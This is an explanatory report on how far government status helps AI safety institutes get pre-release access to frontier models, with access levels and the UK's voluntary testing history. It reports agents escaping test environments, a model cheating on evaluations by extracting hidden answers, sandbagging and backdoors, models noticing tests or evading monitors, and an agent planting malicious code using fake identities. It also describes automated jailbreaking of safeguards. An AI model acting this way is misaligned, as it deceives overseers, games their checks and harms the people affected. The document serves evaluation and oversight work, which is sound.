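# Does government status help AI safety bodies get early access to frontier models and sensitive information?

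## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what the question is

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia have since set up their own, and the European Union gave related work to an office that is also a regulator. The British, American and European bodies want to examine the most capable models before public release and to see information that developers normally keep confidential. It is not obvious how much being part of a government helps them, because government status can bring several advantages and no single body has them all.

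A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were two examples in the autumn of 2026. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The same model may draft a letter, write software, explain a laboratory method or look for security flaws in a bank's network, so an inspector cannot check it against one job, as they would check a car's brakes.

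An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Testers may question a model about dangerous pathogens, or put it in a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. They may also try to get past its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring its developer uses to limit misuse. Agents, models that carry out many steps without a person prompting each one, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

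Pre-deployment access means being able to run such tests before the developer releases the model to customers or the public. Testers depend on the developer for this access, whereas after release they can open an account like anyone else.

### Why test before release

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They cannot recall the copies afterwards, a point on which Members of Parliament heard evidence in 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A company can withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers, but early testing still gives it time to fix problems. The British institute reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.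 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

Governments also have a reason not to leave testing to the companies. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Three years later, they still largely judge the safety of their own models. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own safety threshold and decides whether its model meets it.

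Models can also be dangerous before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. It wants controls on training and on a company's internal use of its models, as well as on release. A test in the last days before launch comes too late for accidents of that kind, so it matters a good deal whether access "before release" means months ahead or days ahead.

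### The three bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit that November. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 to signal a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October, the Treasury added £120 million over an unstated number of years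 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

AISI tests models but "is not a regulator", in the words of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The committee now wants a law that would give such powers to a new regulator and leave AISI as a source of technical evidence.

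The American counterpart has had three names since President Biden's administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The latest change affected little besides the name, since the tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

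Under that remit the centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, giving priority to cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which it could examine without permission because the Chinese company Z.ai had released the model for download. The centre also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a duty that is unusual for a safety tester and has no British equivalent. None of these duties gives it power over developers. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

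The centre also has little money. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. On its figures, the British body has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to the White House.

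The European Union's AI Office dates from May 2024 and is part of DG Connect, the European Commission's technology department. Because it is not an agency with its own grant, it has no funding figure directly comparable to the British and American ones. The office belongs to the same international network of AI safety institutes as the other two, but it is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Most of the Act's duties for a model begin when its provider first supplies it in the EU, so it is uncertain how much these powers help with models that are not yet available there.

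### What a developer risks by opening up

Anyone with a test account on an unreleased model can see what the developer's next product can do and roughly when it will arrive, which competitors would pay to know. Testers who attack safeguards learn working methods for defeating them. If they also see design documents or the weights, the developer could lose the product through a leak. Any further access that would make the test more thorough also increases the risk.

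Delay is a more immediate worry. When President Trump signed an executive order on model testing in 2026, analysts told the Hindustan Times that companies might rethink their release plans if security officials could call a model risky and hold it up (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that an overzealous process would slow deployment no matter who ran it. By July the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

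Companies also have publicity to consider, since no company wants a poor public rating from a government laboratory. The US centre published assessments of what models could do and how they compared with one another until the White House stopped this in June 2026.

Test results may also serve as evidence against the company that allowed the test. The clearest case is the AI Office, which can use what it learns to enforce the law. Testers without powers of their own can also pose a risk to companies, because they work for governments that have them. Transformer reports that the US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, used export controls to block the company's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer judges that the tests had little influence on the decision, but a company's lawyers would still notice the timing.

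Developers nonetheless cooperate, and some want more of it. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Expert testers can help a company find faults before its customers do, and cooperating may also earn it some goodwill from officials. Anything about a government that lowers the risks of cooperating or raises the rewards should therefore get its testers better access.

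### What "government status" may consist of

Most accounts attribute the British institute's success mainly to its reputation and skill. A company has more reason to share a model with people who are likely to find something. Skill is not unique to governments, though. METR and Apollo Research, two independent evaluators (organisations outside both the developer and the state that test models), also rely on their skill. A government can still help by paying for skilled people and lending them prestige.

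Handling secrets securely is closer to something that only states do well. Governments vet staff, run classified networks and have intelligence agencies to advise them. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. If developers hold back because they fear leaks, this security should matter a lot. Private evaluators can match part of it with locked rooms and strict contracts.

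Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can legally compel developers to cooperate. At least on paper, its access doesn't depend on their willingness, because they face a penalty if they refuse.

Political influence can make refusal awkward even when no law compels agreement. A head of government can invite chief executives to a summit and ask them for a promise, as Sunak did at Bletchley Park. UK AISI now sits in the prime minister's own office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also his adviser on AI. The US centre is much closer to the companies but played only a marginal part in the White House's decisions on Mythos. Influence also works between governments. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said his testers would be able to examine the latest models and credited conversations with the United States and a long relationship of trust, according to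 The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Very few states have authority over a home industry of frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) A state with this authority can also influence other countries' access. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Any advantage Britain had in skill or secrecy did not prevent the interruption, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days.

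The three governments have different advantages. Britain has skill, secure channels and some influence, but it can't compel companies and has no large home industry. The EU can compel companies. The United States has the home industry, but authority over it is exercised by the White House and the Commerce Department rather than the testing centre. Government status could easily help one of the three and not another.

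### Comparisons that can test the claim

UK AISI said in a September 2026 letter that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Because the developer and model are the same for every organisation, differences between companies' attitudes cannot explain which organisations had access.

According to Computer Weekly, MPs worried in 2024 that the British institute could not get some models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park. By February 2026 it had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. That improvement is weak evidence about the effect of status, because the institute's money, staff and reputation had also grown. The 17 days of September and October are better evidence, because an institute's skill would not disappear and return in under three weeks, so the cause must lie in Washington.

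Only a comparison between governments can contrast voluntary agreements with legal powers. It is also the least controlled comparison, because the British, American and European bodies differ in nearly every respect.

The most relevant comparison is between public and private evaluators. The Associated Press reports that companies can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it. But UK AISI and the US centre have no stronger legal guarantee of access, so any advantage they have over METR or Apollo Research must show in what developers actually give them.

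Three other factors could produce the same pattern as government status. Skill is the hardest to separate out, because it is both a possible cause of access and a result of it. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The British testers may be better, although the US centre has some of the strongest technical people in Washington. The British may equally have had more time with the models, or the US centre may have given its findings only to officials. Funding is easier to observe, and UK AISI has far more of it, so any lead it has over the US centre or a small non-profit may owe more to its budget than to its government status.

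METR and UK AISI differ in nationality as well as government status, since METR is American and private while UK AISI is British and public. If a model reaches METR first, the reason may be that METR is based in California rather than that it is private. Apollo Research, a private evaluator with British roots, helps to separate the two explanations. A restriction on foreigners should affect Apollo as much as UK AISI, but Apollo should not benefit from a privilege reserved for governments.

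## What an evaluator needs: the model, the information and the time

Two evaluators with pre-deployment access to a model can have very different chances of finding its flaws. One may have four days with a version that refuses most dangerous requests, while the other has a month, a version that rarely refuses, and the developer's own test results. Comparing UK AISI with METR or Apollo Research therefore means asking how much access each received, as well as whether it received any.

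In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things that people usually group together as "access". Model access is what an evaluator can do with the model. Model information is what the developer reveals about how it built, tested and protected the model. The evaluation time frame is how long the evaluator has. They based these categories on published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on models whose weights anyone can download. They worry most about false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous capability that the model has. Better access can also prevent false alarms, because an evaluator who can repeat a test is less likely to mistake a fluke for a capability.

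### Asking questions from outside

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. An ordinary customer account has safeguards switched on and limits the number of requests. The safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and the limits may leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics.

Developers can make black-box access much more useful, without exposing any internals, by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If an ordinary version declines to explain a step in a dangerous procedure, the evaluator can't tell whether the model can't explain it or has only been trained to refuse. The difference matters because someone may later find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals. Evaluators can use the helpful-only version to find out how much help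 that person would get.

Developers can also turn off their classifiers, the filters that scan prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. An evaluator who runs the same test with and without them can tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. Checkpoints, which are earlier versions of the model saved during training, let the evaluator see how an ability developed.

Evaluators can also be given access to a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

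Cheating can greatly change a model's results, and an evaluator who sees only the scores could easily mistake it for skill. For its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. It found more attempts at cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR also estimated the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

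Even with generous black-box access, an evaluator cannot try every possible input, so a clean result may only mean that they did not try the right one. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its source code. They consider it unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

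*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. It also carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' view that evaluators often need more than black-box access. An evaluator who had complete design documents but couldn't run the model would also be poorly placed to assess it.

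### Looking inside

Grey-box access gives an evaluator a limited view of the model's internals or some ability to change it. One common form is access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. The evaluator can use them to read off how likely a short answer was, instead of asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers. The evaluator may also see how the classifiers rated each prompt.

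Fine-tuning, training the model further on a modest set of examples, is the more powerful tool. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the abilities without the password, whereas simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do. The method may be unreliable when nobody can write good demonstrations. This will matter most for the most capable models, which may be better at the task than any available expert.

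A grey-box evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to expose. White-box access gives an evaluator the whole model, including its activations (the internal signals it produces while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. With gradients, the evaluator can search for harmful inputs methodically rather than by trial and error. The evaluator can also retrain the model towards any goal and test the classifiers on their own.

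Casper and colleagues illustrate the gain with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Without access to a model's internals, an evaluator testing whether it panders to users' politics can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. An evaluator with that access can check whether the model's activations represent the user's politics at all. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't pander to them.

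Experiments on open models support the general case for giving evaluators more than black-box access. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of suppressing part of a small model's biological knowledge. The method that did best overall cut the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%. The strongest attack that varied only the inputs brought accuracy back to 28%, so a black-box evaluator would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest attack that altered the model itself brought accuracy back to 66%.

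Deeper access helped less with a harder task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team limited time to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. The team classified one of the five correctly without permission to train the models, and two with it. Training recovered the full performance of every concealing model, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so the team could not reliably tell them apart. Recovering the ability matters more than identifying the concealment to an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

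In all of these experiments, the researchers had the models' weights. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model, so the claim that it would help there is a reasonable extrapolation.

Papers also define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class its ordinary form as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after accidents, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a system's logs and instructions but no view of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement of "grey-box access" unless it lists what testers could do.

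### What the developer can tell

Casper and colleagues call background information "outside-the-box access". Charnock and colleagues divide it into four kinds and rank each from minimal to comprehensive disclosure.

Information about training data helps an evaluator predict what a model may have learned. At the minimal level, a developer names the topics it excluded and the "dual-use" topics it kept, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A fuller account includes an estimate of how much dangerous material got past the filters. If a developer claims to have removed certain virology papers, the evaluator can test the model on that material to check whether the removal worked. Competitors would like this information too, because choosing data is part of how a company makes a better model.

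Internal test results let an evaluator check the developer's safety claims and look for gaps. If a model scores low in outside tests, the developer's results can help show whether the model is weak or the testers tested it badly. Full reports also show whether the company published only results obtained with safeguards on. At a minimum, a developer can give an assurance without documents, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's.

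Information about the design of safeguards covers how the filters are structured, the thresholds at which they act and how often they err. An evaluator can use these details to aim tests at likely weak points instead of searching blindly, but an attacker could use them the same way.

Deployment plans describe the system that people will use, including the model's standing instructions, the tools it can operate and its scaffolding, which is the software that lets it carry out a long task as an agent. Scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same, so an evaluator who tests a model without its tools may underestimate what the product can do.

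Evaluators receive much of this information as statements that they cannot verify. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on the company's assertions about the model's expected capabilities and the pressures it faced in training. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model. METR found this reassuring because the company had evidently noticed the bad behaviour. But it warned that a later model with fewer known incidents might just be better at evading the monitors. Ruling that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-deployment testing doesn't provide.

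### How long is long enough

In September 2025 Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* dates UK AISI's access to 22 September and says that both organisations sent their summaries "on fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues give the length of access as less than a week in one place and one week in another. They also give one week for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days is considered suitable for most evaluations.

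A week was enough for UK AISI and Apollo to produce findings, which both called preliminary. UK AISI found that the model remarked, without prompting, that it was in a test in 16.6% of cases, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo found little strategic deception, but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Settling that doubt would have required designing, running and checking more realistic tests, which Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually cannot do in three weeks or less. In a short window, evaluators mostly use tools they already have.

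Time matters partly because an evaluator who can make more attempts is less likely to miss a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail, and the evaluator misses the ability, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 3 attempts all fail | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Attempts needed to cut the chance of a miss below 5% |
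|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7³ ≈ 34% | 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% | 9 |
| 5% | 0.95³ ≈ 86% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% | 59 |

If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, an evaluator who makes ten attempts instead of three is very unlikely to miss the ability, but at 5% the evaluator will miss it more often than not even with ten. A 5% rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker who tries a hundred times can expect about five successes.

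No realistic number of tests can reliably catch very rare behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw about once in every million times it writes code. Even 52,000 trials, roughly the size of one of Anthropic's test suites, would have only about a 5% chance of catching such a model.

The table overstates what repetition alone can achieve, because the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same chance of success whatever happened in the others, and often they are not. If the evaluator has worded the task badly or the test software is broken, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and running another fifty will not help. An evaluator can run many attempts at once if the developer allows enough requests, but people need days to read the records, find the fault and repair the test.

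Model access can partly make up for a lack of time. Log-probabilities, for example, reduce the number of samples needed for a firm estimate. More documents help less in a short window because evaluators don't have time to read them. Information also can't always replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a black-box tester may miss a backdoor even with the entire training dataset.

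### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, which they abbreviate to AL. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Outline of training data; standing instructions and tools; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
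| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds technical settings for deployment and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds all internals, retraining towards any goal and direct access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports, filter thresholds and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that can protect the developer's secrets |

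They offer AL1 as current "best practice", but practice has often fallen short of it. A test of Sonnet 4.5 lasted one week, about a quarter of the time that AL1 requires. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an account of earlier joint testing by the British and American institutes in 2024, also mentions only a "limited period" of access.

Companies have already offered parts of AL2. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities in the past, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and the US centre several versions of their safeguards, along with filter scores and lists of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires or had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They think companies could provide AL2 today and regard AL3 as experimental.

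Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only what companies and evaluators have made public, so it would miss a confidential arrangement with a government. Practice has also changed since January 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information. Raw reasoning still counts as black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, so the main advances were the confidential information and the access to models that the companies were using internally.

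### The price of opening up

Each kind of deeper access adds its own risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some circumstances they could help somebody reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyber-attack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

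Tests without safeguards can also go wrong on their own. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developer's safeguards off, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic nevertheless tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some external cyber evaluations, so other evaluators lost access, at least for a while.

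Evaluations also take up developers' staff time. Staff have to set up the special versions, answer questions and supervise the testers, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A longer evaluation may delay the release. If the developer keeps improving the model during testing, the evaluator may test a version rather different from the final product.

Casper and colleagues group the proposed remedies into technical, physical and legal measures. Technical measures keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators run tests through a controlled interface. Evaluators might first practise on a mock model, then submit their finished tests for the real one. Physical measures bring evaluators to a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Legal measures include non-disclosure agreements, rules on conflicts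 of interest and penalties for breaches, as in financial auditing. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester does, and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Interfaces and non-disclosure agreements are already in use, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under both. This suggests that AL2 is feasible, although neither measure alone would stop an agent from escaping onto the internet. The case for safe white-box access rests mostly on analogies with nuclear inspectors and financial auditors, who work within legal systems that frontier AI largely lacks. Casper and colleagues admit that companies may be unable to bind visitors as firmly as employees, and they call the design of a secure and flexible interface an open research problem. Withholding the weights is not enough, because an evaluator could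 work them out from some combinations of internal data.

Newer tools are not ready for routine use at this scale. Secure enclaves are protected areas of hardware where a test can run without exposing either side's secrets, but they still need all parties to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient on large computations. They conclude that developers can "likely" manage the risks, but they report no trial in which a developer gave outsiders white-box access to a frontier model and measured what leaked.

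In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including their governance and internal use of models, and they define four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so they call for pilots. Their co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access. This doesn't justify dismissing the proposals, but a developer deciding whether to open its most valuable model has few results from people who wouldn't benefit from that access.

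## The UK's voluntary testing arrangements

UK AISI tests most of the leading Western models, but it cannot compel developers to take part, and they can leave their agreements without penalty. The arrangement began with a summit promise that was much looser than ministers made it sound, and it produced little early access in its first six months.

### What developers promised at Bletchley Park

The promise appears in *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement that the UK government issued as chair at the close of the November 2023 summit. It lists ten industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the European Union also took part. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI safety but is absent from the testing statement.

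The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that models should be tested both before and after they go into use. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and running their own safety tests. Governments planned to build up public testing teams, work towards common methods and share results with other countries where it was safe to do so.

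No company committed to providing a model. The statement sets no deadline, minimum length of access or penalty, and it doesn't list what testers should receive, such as a version of the model without refusals or the developer's own results. A developer could endorse the whole statement and still release its next model without contacting the new institute.

The statement also put Britain at a disadvantage by giving the US government the main role in outside testing for most of the companies present. Each government would see to the evaluation of models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Britain's claim to a role rested on weaker wording. The participants foresaw collaboration with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which gave Britain a reason to build a capable team quickly. They also preserved every government's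 responsibility to protect its citizens from models in use on its territory.

The UK government described the outcome in stronger terms, announcing that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan" for safety testing. In a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness called it a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". In the press, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) likewise described voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for government evaluation before deployment. Under the actual wording, a company that gave no early access in 2024 had disappointed the British government but had not clearly broken a commitment.

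### A slow start

At first the institute could not have tested much anyway. The chair of the AI Security Institute recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department had one AI researcher in June 2023. The institute did not publish its list of planned tests until February 2024. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model, which it did not name, before release. Its first published technical results came from an April 2024 exercise on models that were already public, so it did not need early access for them.

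Developers were slow too. That spring Politico reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give the institute the agreed early access to their latest models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The institute wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to share more later. Both accounts can be true, since a company may engage with the institute for some time before giving it access to a model.

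The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, blamed the voluntary framework for the lack of access. In *Safety first?*, it also argued that the British approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance and needed to pay more attention to context. Better access would not have met this second objection, because a model that passes laboratory tests may still cause harm in the setting where people use it.

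In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. But they were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute carry out the early testing that was supposed to be a major focus of its work. Computer Weekly quoted them as writing that this, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. Six months after Bletchley, the MPs responsible for scrutinising the science department could not tell which companies had cooperated, and they asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested.

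In the same month, Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, where Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and their risk assessments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Outsiders can check such a promise more easily than a promise to collaborate, because they can see whether a report has appeared. But a developer can keep it without giving government testers anything beyond what it publishes.

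The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, and critics who thought a company had broken them could do little except complain. In an August 2025 open letter published by the activist group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaching the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information.

The Labour government, which had replaced the Conservatives, replied to the science committee on 10 January 2025, fourteen months after Bletchley. Ministers had presented the testing arrangement as a landmark, but according to the law firm Wiggin, the government was still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after release. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

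### Which models the institute has tested

Even so, access had improved by then. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that officials counted 16 models tested in that year, including one from OpenAI. The officials said that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The institute also tests models that are already on the market, so it may not have had early access to all 16.

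In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly ran the first pre-release tests with detailed public results, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Joint testing fit the Bletchley wording well, since the developer's home government took part alongside a capable partner. But because the American institute was involved, these tests are weak evidence of what Britain could have obtained alone.

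Anthropic continued to give the institute early access to its models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, making it the first Anthropic model to go through pre-release evaluations without the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

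OpenAI's cooperation did not stop at the same time. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Britain has a separate relationship with each company, so a good one with OpenAI does not give it access to a model from Anthropic.

Google's record is harder to follow. Officials named the company among the early volunteers in 2024, and in October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. The tests were meant to find risks before Google released the model more widely, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Testing before a wider release is a weaker form of early access than testing before anyone outside the company can use the model, but officials tend to call both "pre-deployment".

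In August 2026, Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail*. The claim allows for exceptions and does not cover Chinese developers. Two months later, Narayan announced that testing of the newest models was under way, but The Indian Express noted that he did not name all of them.

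In October 2026, MPs questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on subjects including how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The institute and senior officials also appeared at the session.

### What developers get in return

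Developers that give the institute access to a model have its safeguards tested by a skilled team at public expense. The New York Times observed the team's process in May 2026. The testers first ask a chatbot directly for something dangerous. When it refuses, they use a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until the safeguards fail. They pass the results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Xander Davies, the American who leads the team, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

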